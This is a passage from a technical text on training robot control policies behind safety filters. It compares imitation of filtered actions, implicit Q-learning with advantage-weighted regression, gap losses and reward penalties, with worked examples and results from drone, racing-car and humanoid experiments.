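1. Run the current policy with the filter on. At every step, log the observation, the proposed action, the corrected action, the reward, the next observation and whether the episode ended. Log the slack too if the filter can relax its constraints. The observation must be the one the policy will have after training, even if the filter uses more information.
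2. Use the corrected action as the regression target. Keep the proposed action as well, because the gap cannot be computed without it.
3. Give corrected steps extra weight. Gadipudi and colleagues multiply the weight by $1 + 5c$, where $c$ is the size of the gap divided by the largest permitted action, capped at 1. With a limit of 2 m/s, a gap of 0.7 m/s gives $c = 0.35$ and a factor of 2.75.
4. Apply the loss to the output that the robot will execute after training. A policy that explores outputs a mean and a spread, and the deployed robot uses the mean. A loss on random draws would also shrink the spread towards zero and end exploration.
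5. Collect new data with the filter still on, and repeat.

The result depends on where the proposals come from. If the policy makes them itself, an action that the filter leaves unchanged differs from the policy's mean only by exploration noise, so copying it teaches nothing. Near the boundary, copying makes the policy slower. Suppose its mean speed is already at the limit of 0.3 m/s and it explores with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The filter cuts the faster draws to 0.3 m/s and leaves the slower ones unchanged, so the average executed speed is 0.22 m/s. Regression moves the mean to 0.22 m/s, the next round of data moves it to about 0.17 m/s, and the policy stays safe but keeps slowing with each further round.

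A designer can prevent this by having a separate controller make the proposals, or by using the reward to decide which executed actions the policy should copy.

### Copying the correction or the corrected action

An early form of the idea copied the correction itself. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, built a controller from three parts:

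$$u_k(x) = u^{\text{RL}}_k(x) + u^{\text{bar}}_k(x) + u^{\text{CBF}}_k(x).$$

The first term is the policy after $k$ rounds of training, the middle term is a second network that reproduces the corrections from all earlier rounds, and the last is the correction from a barrier filter. After each round, Cheng and colleagues fitted the second network to the sum of its previous output and the filter's new correction. The next policy update started from what the robot had done instead of from an unsafe proposal. Including the network's previous output in the target also preserved old corrections after the filter had stopped making them.

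However, a stored correction goes out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the policy proposes 1.0 m/s beside the obstacle and the network learns a correction of −0.7 m/s. If the policy's output later rises to 1.2 m/s, adding the correction gives 0.5 m/s, and the filter still has to remove 0.2 m/s. If the output falls to 0.6 m/s, the result is −0.1 m/s, and the agent backs away from an obstacle it could safely approach. The corrected action, 0.3 m/s, is a valid target in both cases.

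Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using a filter whose model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. In the runs they illustrate, the filter had stopped making corrections by the last round. This suggests that the other two parts had learned its behaviour, at least in the states those runs visited. But the filter remained part of the final controller, and they did not test the controller without it.

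### Filtering a reference controller's actions

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains policies that control large robot teams without a filter. During training, a nominal controller that ignores collisions proposes the actions. A filter corrects the whole team's actions jointly, and each robot's policy learns to match its own part of the corrected actions. The barrier function is a network trained alongside the policy, so the filter improves during training. A second loss term penalises the policy directly for breaking the barrier condition. The policy network outputs only a deviation from the nominal action, which leaves it less to learn.

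Earlier methods of this kind trained the policy towards the unfiltered nominal action and relied on the penalty for safety. The two terms then conflict. Suppose the nominal speed is 1.0 m/s, the limit is 0.3 m/s, and the loss above the limit is

$$\eta\,(u-1.0)^2 + (u-0.3)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $u = (\eta + 0.3)/(\eta + 1)$, which is 0.65 m/s for $\eta = 1$ and 0.36 m/s for $\eta = 0.1$, and exceeds the limit for every positive $\eta$. If the target is the filtered action, 0.3 m/s, both terms are zero at that speed for any weight. Zhang, So and colleagues found the same pattern with one agent and one obstacle. With the unfiltered target, the policy was too cautious or unsafe unless they tuned the weight, but the filtered target worked at all the weights they show.

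With a policy trained on 8 agents and 8 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision in simulated teams of 256 and 1,024 among 128 obstacles. For robots with nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was over 55%, compared with under 10% for the group's previous method. The new method also identifies safe states and handles motor limits differently, so the filtered target explains only part of that improvement, and the comparison cannot show how much.

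The policies also inherited the nominal controller's inability to resolve deadlocks. As the scenes became more crowded, fewer agents reached their goals. With a competing method that learned from reward, nearly all agents still reached their goals, but there were many more collisions. A policy trained only by imitation cannot learn that a detour would end a deadlock if the filtered controller never takes one. A reward can supply that information, but combining it with imitation requires deciding which action the learning algorithm should treat as the one taken.

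### Which action to store for learning from reward

On-policy algorithms learn only from actions drawn from the current policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who trained their drones with one called proximal policy optimisation, explain that such algorithms must store the proposed action. The reason lies in the update. For a bell-curve policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a stored action $u$ with advantage $A$ pushes the mean by an amount proportional to

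$$A\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Actions sampled from the policy are equally likely to fall on either side of its mean. An error in the critic's estimate of the state's average value shifts every advantage by the same amount, so the resulting updates to the mean cancel on average.

They do not cancel for corrected actions. Suppose $\mu$ is 1.0 m/s, $\sigma$ is 0.2 m/s and the limit is 0.3 m/s. Almost every draw exceeds the limit, so almost every stored action would be 0.3 m/s, which makes the fraction −17.5. If the critic overestimates the state's value by 0.1, every advantage is −0.1, and the update raises the mean speed, away from the label. If it underestimates the value by 0.1, the update lowers the mean speed, so whether the policy becomes safer depends on the critic's error.

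Storing the proposed action avoids this problem, but the critic's value estimate is then flat for actions above the limit. An on-policy method needs another signal, such as a separate imitation loss, to lower the proposed action.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions from any source, so they may store the corrected action as if an expert had chosen it. The stored step is also valid for the robot without the filter, since executing 0.3 m/s leads to the same next state either way. The critic therefore learns the outcomes of safe actions but not of unsafe ones.

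Most off-policy algorithms nevertheless rely in two places on the critic's estimates for actions that may be unsafe and absent from the data. The critic's training target includes the value of the action the policy would take in the next state, and the policy update follows the critic's gradient at the policy's current output. Filtering the next action would correct the training target, but Gadipudi and colleagues calculate that this would require solving the filter 8,192 times per environment step in their setup, which would take about three seconds. The policy update would still depend on the critic's estimate for an unfiltered action.

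*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the storage choices on a simulated quadrotor, using five algorithms with ten training runs each. Storing corrected actions improved performance with a projection filter and worsened it with a filter that substituted a random safe action, most clearly for proximal policy optimisation. This fits the explanation above, since random substitutes are usually further from what the policy would have done. The paper recommends storing corrected actions only for off-policy methods. Penalising unsafe proposals worked best overall. All these tests kept the filter on, so the results could differ without it.

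### Learning values only from executed actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids both questions about unexecuted actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine designed it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, where a critic easily overestimates the value of untried actions. A filtered training log poses a similar problem because the robot never executes the unsafe proposals. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore use the method with corrected actions while continuing to collect new data.

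The method trains two networks. The critic $q(x,u)$ estimates the return from an executed action, and a second network $v(x)$ estimates what a good executed action would earn in that state. Their losses are

$$\mathcal L_q = \mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\big[(r+\gamma\,v(x')-q(x,u^{\text{safe}}))^2\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_v = \mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\big[\ell_\tau\big(q(x,u^{\text{safe}})-v(x)\big)\big], \qquad \ell_\tau(z)=\begin{cases}\tau z^2 & z\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,z^2 & z<0.\end{cases}$$

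The critic's target uses $v(x')$, so computing it doesn't require choosing an action in the next state. With $\tau = 0.5$, $v$ is the average value of the executed actions. With a larger $\tau$, the loss $\ell_\tau$ penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so $v$ moves up towards the values of the better actions. The result is called an expectile. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, $v$ approaches the highest value among the actions in the data.

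The critic keeps the ordinary squared error because, if its loss were asymmetric too, a mediocre action that once led to a good state by luck would look good. The squared error averages over that luck, so the expectile then reflects only differences between actions.

### Advantage-weighted regression

The two networks still have to produce a policy. Advantage-weighted regression does this with the imitation loss from the start of the section, giving more weight to actions that did better than $v$ predicts:

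$$\mathcal L_\pi = \mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\big[\,e^{\beta A}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(x)-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2\big], \qquad A = q(x,u^{\text{safe}})-v(x).$$

If $\beta = 0$, this is plain imitation of everything the robot executed. As $\beta$ grows, the policy copies mainly the best actions.

Suppose the log contains three steps from the state beside the flat obstacle, where the rightward limit is 0.3 m/s. Moving up leads around the obstacle, and moving down leads to a dead end. The critic gives the three executed actions values of 2.6, 1.6 and 1.0. These values average 1.73, and with $\tau = 0.7$ their expectile is $v = 2.0$, because $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.3 \times (0.4 + 1.0)$. The weights below use $\beta = 3$ and the factor for corrected steps, with Gadipudi and colleagues' settings.

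| Proposed (m/s) | Corrected (m/s) | Value | Advantage | $e^{3A}$ | Correction factor | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 6.05 | 2.75 | 96.9% |
| (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.8% |
| (1.8, −0.5) | (0.3, −0.5) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 1.4% |

Plain imitation averages the three corrected actions to (0.27, 0), which sends the agent straight at the obstacle at a safe speed. The weighted average is (0.30, 0.48), which takes it around the obstacle. Weighting by the correction factor alone would give (0.29, −0.12), towards the dead end, because the worst action needed the largest correction. The advantage term is therefore necessary to balance the extra weight on corrections. All three averages are within the speed limit because every target is.

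The unsafe proposals of 1.0 and 1.8 m/s affect only the correction factor. Training never feeds them to the critic or moves the policy towards them. The critic may assign 1.8 m/s an absurdly high value, but training never uses that value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same general lesson from the method, that a policy can improve on its data without searching for the highest value among actions the data do not support.

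Published formulas differ in ways that can cause implementation errors. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), which introduced this form of the algorithm, divides the advantage by $\beta$ instead of multiplying. With $\beta = 3$ in that convention, the best action in the example would get only 1.7 times the exponential weight of the worst, compared with 121 times here. Kostrikov and colleagues write the policy loss with the log-probability of the action, which amounts to the squared error for a bell curve of fixed width, but they omit the minus sign. Without it, gradient descent would push the policy away from the best actions. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) includes the sign.

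The scale of the reward also matters. Gadipudi and colleagues cap the exponential at 100, which an advantage of 1.54 reaches when $\beta = 3$. Their reward for reaching a goal is at least 300, so many useful steps may hit the cap and get the same weight unless the implementation rescales the reward.

### How far the reward can improve the policy

Weighted imitation can do better than any single recorded episode. If one episode contains a good route past the obstacle and another contains a fast run from there to the goal, the critic passes the value of the fast run back to the route, and the policy can combine the two. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods that only evaluate the recorded behaviour, without passing back improved values, did very poorly on maze tasks that required combining episodes.

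But the policy can only copy actions that someone executed. If no proposal led to a detour, weighting the logged actions cannot teach the policy to take one. New behaviour has to come from exploration with the filter on, so the policy should keep collecting data. Gadipudi and colleagues also replace the policy's proposals with those of a goal-directed controller 30% of the time, so that the log always contains successful trips.

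The results suggest that the method mostly solves the aliasing problem. The three-agent policy, trained only on the log, collided in 8% of unfiltered test episodes, compared with 98.3% for soft actor-critic trained behind the same filter. The two methods differ in more than the critic, since advantage-weighted regression is a form of imitation, so the figures do not separate the critic's contribution from that of the regression.

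More optimism brought little benefit in the full method, which adds filter labels from other states. Raising $\tau$ from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the share of agents reaching their goals from 93.2% to 94.2%, with no collisions in the training scenes. In teams of sixteen, the same change increased the share of episodes with a collision from 4.3% to 13.3%.

### Rare corrections and misleading averages

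When corrections make up a small part of the log, a policy with a low average error can still be dangerous. Suppose the filter corrects 2% of steps. One policy matches the label at every uncorrected step but proposes 1.0 m/s at the corrected steps, where the label is 0.3 m/s. Its mean squared error is 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098. Another policy moves 0.1 m/s too fast at every step, for an error of 0.0100. The errors are almost equal, but the first policy drives into the obstacle at full speed. The second slows down as it approaches and, with a gain of 3, stops about 3 cm past $h = 0$, inside the 7.5 cm margin.

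The correction factor separates the two policies by giving corrected steps a weight of 2.75, which raises the average error of the policy that ignores corrections to 0.026 and leaves the other's at 0.010. But squared error ignores direction. An error of 0.2 m/s along the obstacle's surface causes a slight delay, while the same error towards the obstacle uses up 6.7 cm of the margin. The error on corrected steps is therefore worth recording separately, especially its component towards the obstacle.

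Weighting cannot help once the corrections run out. As the policy learns to propose safe actions, the filter intervenes less often, and older corrections drop out of a fixed-size log. The policy may then start exceeding the limit again before new corrections appear. Labels from a nominal controller, as in *GCBF+*, do not run out, because that controller keeps proposing unsafe actions however well the policy behaves.

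## Penalising the gap between proposed and corrected actions

A penalty on the gap between proposed and corrected actions depends on what the policy currently proposes and reaches zero only when the proposal is safe, so it does not run out as logged corrections do.

Designers can penalise the gap in the policy's training loss or in the reward. A gap loss adds the squared gap in the current state to the training loss and needs no critic. A reward penalty subtracts the squared gap from each step's reward. The critic then predicts future penalties along with future rewards, so a penalty near an obstacle also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led there. Markgraf and colleagues call the gap loss myopic because it lacks this effect.

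Suppose an agent is 0.5 m from the obstacle and moving right at 1.0 m/s. The limit there is 1.5 m/s, so the gap is zero and a gap loss gives no signal. But if the policy keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the filter starts correcting it at the fifth step, and by the tenth the gap is 0.60 m/s. With a discount factor of 0.95, the squared gaps over those ten steps add up to 0.69. A critic trained with the reward penalty can therefore favour turning while the agent is still 0.5 m away.

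### The gradient of the gap loss

The gap contains the filter's output, which changes with the proposal, so training would seem to require the filter's derivative. For a projection onto a convex set it does not. Let $C$ be the set of safe actions in a state and $\Pi(u)$ the safe action closest to $u$. Half the squared gap is

$$\varphi(u) = \tfrac12\lVert u-\Pi(u)\rVert^2 = \min_{v\in C}\tfrac12\lVert u-v\rVert^2 .$$

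Now change the proposal by a small amount $\delta$. The old corrected action $\Pi(u)$ is still safe, so the new distance to the set is at most the distance to that point:

$$\varphi(u+\delta)\;\le\;\tfrac12\lVert u+\delta-\Pi(u)\rVert^2=\varphi(u)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2,\qquad g=u-\Pi(u).$$

Because $C$ is convex, $\varphi$ is convex too, which means that $\varphi(u+\delta)+\varphi(u-\delta)\ge 2\varphi(u)$. Applying the upper bound to $-\delta$ then gives a matching lower bound:

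$$\varphi(u+\delta)\;\ge\;\varphi(u)+g\cdot\delta-\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The change in $\varphi$ therefore differs from $g\cdot\delta$ by at most $\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so the gradient is $g$, the gap itself. The flat obstacle shows why the filter's derivative does not appear in the gradient. If the proposal moves along the obstacle's surface, the corrected action moves with it and the distance between them stays the same, and if the proposal moves towards the obstacle, the corrected action does not move.

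For a policy network, Cao and Borrelli average this over $N$ training states:

$$\nabla_\theta\Phi=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\frac{\partial\pi_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\big(\pi_\theta(x_i)-\Pi(\pi_\theta(x_i))\big).$$

In code, this means running the filter on the policy's current output, treating the result as a constant, and taking one regression step towards it. The gap loss is thus an imitation loss whose labels the filter recomputes at every update, which requires a new filter call for every state in the update. Aliasing does not flatten this loss either.

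If the safe set is not convex, the result still holds wherever the closest safe action is unique. It is not unique when the proposed action is midway between a safe left swerve and a safe right swerve, and a tiny change in the proposal then switches the target from one swerve to the other. A filter that substitutes a fallback action is not a projection, so regression towards its output no longer follows the gradient of the gap. Ju and colleagues use a related term, called an anticipation loss, for a simulated four-legged robot. Their version passes gradients through the filter, and the robot still uses the filter after training.

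### Where the pull stops

The gap and its gradient are zero everywhere in the safe set. If each step halves the gap for the agent beside the obstacle, its proposed speed falls from 1.0 to 0.65 and then 0.475 m/s, approaching the limit of 0.3 m/s but never going below it.

Moving the policy to the boundary of the safe set is enough when the best safe action lies there, as it often does when the goal is behind an obstacle. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the loss cannot move the policy to a best action well inside the set, as is needed for a quadrotor holding its balance. Stopping at the boundary also leaves no room for error, because a network whose outputs scatter evenly around the limit violates it in about half the states. The designer can compensate by computing the gap to a slightly stricter set. Cao and Borrelli, for instance, narrowed their race track by 0.02 m for the filter.

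A policy that imitates an unsafe expert while training on the gap loss settles at a compromise outside the safe set. *GCBF+* avoided a similar compromise by changing its imitation target. With an expert speed of 1.0 m/s and a gap loss of weight $\lambda$, the policy exceeds the safe speed by $0.7/(1+\lambda)$ m/s. Cao and Borrelli prove more generally that if the task loss still pulls outwards at the best safe policy, no finite weight makes training settle there. Wherever training does settle, the distance to the safe set equals the size of the task gradient divided by $\lambda$.

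A large weight $\lambda$ on the gap loss also slows down the imitation, because with this imitation loss, gradient descent is guaranteed to be stable only for step sizes below $2/(1+\lambda)$. That limit is 1 for $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.02 for $\lambda = 100$.

### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli alternate between the two losses instead of minimising their weighted sum. Each round takes one gradient step on the imitation loss, then $K$ steps on the gap loss alone. This is modelled on projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes a step on the objective and then moves to the nearest permitted point. The method cannot set a network's outputs directly, so it uses the steps on the gap loss to approximate that move.

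Suppose that in a single state the imitation step moves the speed a tenth of the way to 1.0 m/s and each safety step halves the speed's excess over the limit. The speed then settles 0.064 m/s above the limit with one safety step per round, 0.010 m/s above with three, and about 0.0005 m/s above with seven.

A block of fixed length always leaves some excess, so the block grows with the round number $t$:

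$$K_t=\lceil c\,\log(t+2)\rceil .$$

If each safety step multiplies the remaining error by at most $q<1$, the whole block multiplies it by at most $(t+2)^{-c\log(1/q)}$. This factor tends to zero even though the block grows very slowly. The racing experiment set the block length using a base-2 logarithm, rounded down, so the block reached eight steps only near the end of the 300 epochs.

The block can compute its target actions once or recompute them at every step. Suppose the policy that cannot distinguish an obstacle at 0.1 m from one at 0.5 m again proposes 1.0 m/s for both, and the filter corrects these actions to 0.3 and 1.0 m/s respectively. If the targets stay fixed, regression converges to their average, 0.65 m/s, and further steps do not lower the speed. If the filter recomputes the targets at every step, they are 0.3 and 0.65 m/s once the policy proposes 0.65 m/s. Only the nearer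 obstacle's target is then below the proposed speed, so the speed keeps falling until it reaches 0.3 m/s. This is safe at both obstacles, though slower than necessary at the farther one.

Fixed targets lead to safe outputs in general only if the network can represent all of them exactly. Refreshed targets require only that each safety step move the outputs roughly towards the safe set. Cao and Borrelli stack the outputs for all training states into one vector and measure the angle between the direction it moves and the direct route to the safe set. The sine of this angle is $\kappa_S$. In the example, both outputs move equally when only one should, so the angle is 45° and $\kappa_S$ is 0.71.

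If $\kappa_S$ stays below some constant less than 1, each step makes at least a minimum of progress and the blocks keep growing, the outputs converge to the safe set on the training states. A second number, $\kappa$, measures how far the imitation step strays from its own direct route. If $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$, the final distance from the best safe outputs is at most

$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\;d_\star ,$$

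where $d_\star$ is the distance of the expert's actions from the safe set. The bound is loose. In the two-obstacle example it allows 2.4 times $d_\star$, while the actual distance is $d_\star$.

Cao and Borrelli first tested the method on a point mass with limits on position, speed and acceleration, a problem for which they could compute the best safe solution. The network output a plan of 20 accelerations. It left the permitted region in 58% of episodes when trained on the task cost alone. A weighted gap loss cut this to 1% at a weight of 1,000. The plans were closest to the optimum at a weight of 100, but 10% of episodes still left the region. The alternating method had 0 to 1% violations for all three values of $c$ and needed fewer gradient steps.

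About 70% of the training states in this problem needed a correction, but only 1.5% did in a variant where the network output a single action. In that variant, more than 93% of the change that each safety block made to the outputs was in states that needed no correction, and the method stalled. Collision avoidance usually resembles the variant, because most states are far from any obstacle.

### Racing without a filter

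The main test was a simulated car on an L-shaped track. A predictive controller served as the expert in DAgger, a procedure in which the learning policy does part of the driving and the expert labels the states it reaches. The filter accepted an action if a backup policy, which braked and steered towards the centreline, could then keep the car on the track for 15 steps. It searched 57 candidate actions for the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. Cao and Borrelli tested the trained networks without the filter, from 120 starting points per training run, for up to 12 laps.

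| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Imitation of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Weighted sum, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Weighted sum, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Alternating, fixed targets | 6.1% | 5.142 |
| Alternating, refreshed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 |

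The alternating method with refreshed targets cut the share of episodes with violations from 15% to 1% without increasing lap time. It had about one-sixth as many violations as the weighted sum at its best weight. Its seven violating episodes, out of 720, came from two of the six training runs. A policy trained on labels from a filter that never let the expert leave the track still left it in 6.7% of episodes. Refreshing the targets accounts for most of the improvement over the fixed-target version, which made the same number of safety steps.

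The alternating method also has a weight, which scales its safety steps. It violated the limits in 1.2% of episodes at weights of 10 and 100, and in 12.7% at weights of 1 and below. At a weight of 0.1, the weighted sum did better. Lap times barely changed over the whole range, so the designer can choose a large weight. In the weighted sum, a large weight made the car slower and less safe.

The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used different optimisers for the gap loss and the weighted sum had only three training runs at its best weight. But extra computation does not explain the difference. With a weight of 10 and as many filter calls as the alternating method, the weighted sum still had violations in 5.7% of episodes and lapped 0.05 seconds slower.

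The theory does not explain the result either. Cao and Borrelli state that racing lies outside the conditions of their analysis. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states in the safety blocks, and 88 to 95% of each block's squared output change occurred in states that needed no correction. That puts $\kappa_S$ at about 0.94 or more, too high for the bound on the distance from the best safe outputs to apply. The safe set was also not convex, and the filter only approximated the projection.

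Cao and Borrelli think the safety steps helped by improving the training data. The steps were largest early in training, when the policy was helping to decide which states the expert labelled. To test this explanation, they trained new networks by plain imitation on the final data from runs of the alternating method. These networks had violations in 3.6% of episodes, close to the 2.5% for the policies that had collected the data. Networks trained on data from plain imitation runs had violations in 30.6%. The data alone can therefore produce most of the benefit. But they did not retrain on data from the weighted sum, so it is unknown whether better data also explains the advantage over that method. The safety steps are unlikely to help as much on a fixed log, where they cannot affect which states are labelled.

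### Charging the gap to the reward

The reward penalty changes one line of the training code:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert u-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2 .$$

With $w = 1$, the penalty in the running example is 0.49. The filter has already computed the corrected action, so computing the penalty takes no extra filter calls.

The penalty belongs to the proposed action. If an off-policy algorithm stores the corrected action with the penalised reward, the log will contain a reward of −0.49 for 0.3 m/s, and the critic will learn to assign a low value to the action the filter recommended. To prevent this, either the critic must train on proposed actions or a separate critic must handle the penalties. Markgraf and colleagues developed the second option for methods that pass gradients through the filter.

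In theory, the weight of this penalty hardly matters, because aliased proposals earn the same task reward and only the unsafe ones are penalised. Any positive weight therefore makes 0.3 m/s strictly better than 1.0 m/s, and the penalty never conflicts with the task reward, unlike the terms in the weighted sum of losses. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly argue that a policy that is optimal for the penalised reward never triggers the filter. They add that the weight affects behaviour in practice, and that training does not guarantee such a policy.

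Exploration is one reason. Take again the policy that draws its speed from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and suppose the return rises by 1 for every m/s of executed speed. Raising the mean then increases the expected return at a rate equal to the probability of a draw below 0.3. It increases the expected penalty at a rate of $2w$ times the average excess over 0.3, with slower draws counted as zero. Training settles where the two rates are equal:

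| Weight $w$ | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 3.1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | −0.02 |

The deployed robot executes the policy's mean action. With a small weight, it drives at twice the limit. With a very large weight, it stops, because standing still is the only way to keep the speeds randomly sampled during training below the limit. As the standard deviation shrinks, all five speeds approach 0.3 m/s, in agreement with the theory. Reducing exploration towards the end of training therefore makes the choice of weight less important.

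### A reward with two terms

Yang and colleagues use a different penalty in their method, CBF-RL. With the barrier condition written as $a\cdot u\ge b$, it is

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min(a\cdot u-b,\;0)+\Big(e^{-\lVert u-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2}-1\Big).$$

The first term is the amount by which the proposed action violates the barrier condition. In the example it is $-1.0+0.3=-0.70$. The second term depends on the gap between the proposed and corrected actions. With the paper's setting of $\sigma = 0.5$, it is $e^{-1.96}-1=-0.86$.

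The second term cannot fall below −1, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason why it does not destabilise training. However, it flattens out as the gap grows. At a gap of 2 m/s its slope is practically zero, and a policy would learn almost nothing from it. The first term has the same slope at every distance from the safe set, so it still provides a training signal at large gaps. Near the boundary, the slope of a squared gap falls to zero, so a linear penalty is better than a squared one at removing small remaining violations.

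In the navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum by 100, so one step at 1.0 m/s beside the obstacle would incur a penalty of 156 points, compared with 1 point for a collision. The penalty for any proposal more than about 0.13 m/s over the limit exceeded the 20 points that a full-speed step towards the goal could earn. The policy therefore learned obstacle avoidance almost entirely from this penalty rather than from collisions.

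They trained one policy with both the filter and the penalty, and another with the penalty alone, and gave both the same test in 1,000 random worlds. They then repeated the comparison with random disturbances to the agent's velocity, scaled to 20% of its maximum.

| Training | Filter in the test | Success | Success with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | on | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and penalty | off | 92.7% | 91.7% |
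| Penalty only | off | 91.9% | 87.6% |

Without the penalty, the filter-trained policy reached only 38.7% with its filter off, so the penalty removed most of the dependence on the filter. Switching the filter off still raised the penalised policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

In the last two rows, filtering during training added only 0.8 points to the penalty's result in undisturbed worlds, less than the standard error of the difference (about 1.2 points). With disturbances it added 4.1 points, about three standard errors, but each figure seems to come from a single training run, and results could vary that much between runs. The clearer benefit of the filter was faster training without crashes. An engineer who trains only in simulation, where crashes do no damage, could probably leave actions unfiltered and still use the filter's formula to compute the penalty.

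### Trials on a humanoid

Yang and colleagues also trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the hardware without a filter. The policies set target positions for 12 leg joints 50 times a second. In the obstacle trials, the robot used a depth camera to locate obstacles and represented them as cylinders. When an operator's command would have driven it into one, the robot changed its velocity and avoided the collision.

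The blind stair climbing took place on wooden steps 0.14 m high and on concrete stairs outdoors. On steps 0.3 m high, the robot caught its foot and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms, but climbed up and down with the policy trained with them. During training, the critic received a height map of the ground, but the policy did not. A reward penalty allows this because only the simulator needs access to the gap between proposed and corrected actions.

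These trials show that the approach can work on a complex machine, but Yang and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or the failure rate, so its reliability is unclear. For the stairs, they also changed how the reward treated foot height and added a penalty on foot forces, so the barrier terms may not fully explain the result.

### The drone experiments

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty weight. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds while staying inside position limits slightly smaller than the figure. For each weight, they ran training five times with a predictive filter, a squared-gap penalty and safe starting states. Each step earned at most 1 point, so a perfect flight would score 250. The returns below exclude the penalty.

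| Weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, all four weights give nearly the same return, and a weight of 1 gives the highest. But the policy trained with that weight collects only 31 points without the filter, equivalent to 0.6 seconds of perfect tracking. A weight of 10 lowers the filtered return by less than 2% and produces a policy that can fly without the filter. Choosing the weight by filtered return would therefore select the wrong policy for filter-free deployment, because that return doesn't show whether a policy can fly on its own.

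A policy can earn a high return with the filter off and still fly unsafely. All the policies violated the constraints without the filter, although less often at higher penalty weights. A policy trained with no filter and no penalty scored 222 when flown unfiltered, more than any in the table, because nothing had taught it to respect the constraints. At a weight of 10, the unfiltered return also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50 compared with 14 with the filter on, so some flights must have gone badly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even when training penalises corrections.

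They also flew a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, five times with each of three penalty weights. The returns were 314, 316 and 306 out of a possible 375 for weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, compared with 264 for a policy trained with neither filter nor penalty. The filter was on in these flights, so they suggest that the penalty helps a policy work well with a filter, but they don't show how the policy would fly without one.

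### Setting the weight

A weight from one project is a poor guide for another, because it depends on the units of the action and the scale of the reward. Yang and colleagues used a weight of 100 with rewards of up to 20 points per step, while the drones needed about 10 with rewards of at most 1 point per step. A reasonable first guess is a weight that makes the penalty for a typical gap about equal to the reward for a good step. In the running example, the gap is 0.7 m/s and the reward is 1 point per step, so the weight would be about 2. The designer can then raise the weight by factors of three or ten and test each policy in simulation with the filter off.

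Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights on four simulated tasks. The table gives the average number of corrections per episode, followed by the return, for deterministic policies. The filter stayed on, so the number of corrections only indirectly indicates how each policy would behave without it.

| Weight | Quadrotor | Building energy | Pendulum | Obstacle navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194, −49 | 17, −16 | 0, −12 | 84, −34 |
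| 0.1 | 170, −50 | 3, −19 | 0, −13 | 86, −34 |
| 0.5 | 64, −44 | 0.4, −20 | 0, −29 | 80, −33 |
| 1 | 66, −43 | 0, −23 | 0.1, −23 | 94, −39 |
| 2 | 46, −43 | 0, −21 | 0, −45 | 97, −48 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 seems too small for the quadrotor, since the filter still corrects most steps and the return is no better than without a penalty. Raising the weight reduces the corrections and increases the return, because the same actions keep the quadrotor balanced and safe. Even at a weight of 2, the filter makes 46 corrections per episode, so this policy is not ready to fly without the filter.

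Once the penalty weight is large enough to stop the corrections, raising it further usually lowers the return. In the building task, where the policy controls a battery and a heat pump, a weight of 0.5 removes nearly all corrections, and higher weights only lower the return. The pendulum task needed no penalty because its policy hardly ever triggered the filter, and a weight of 2 made its return almost four times worse.

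In obstacle navigation, the task closest to the running example, raising the weight, which is the usual response to frequent corrections, led to more corrections and a lower return. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the task and safety, as an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal. With a second algorithm, which trains stochastic policies, corrections rose from 57 per episode without a penalty to 100 at weights of 1 and 2. If corrections and return both get worse as the weight rises, the designer should lower the weight and add labels from a controller that can steer around the obstacle.

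## Passing gradients through a projection or barrier layer

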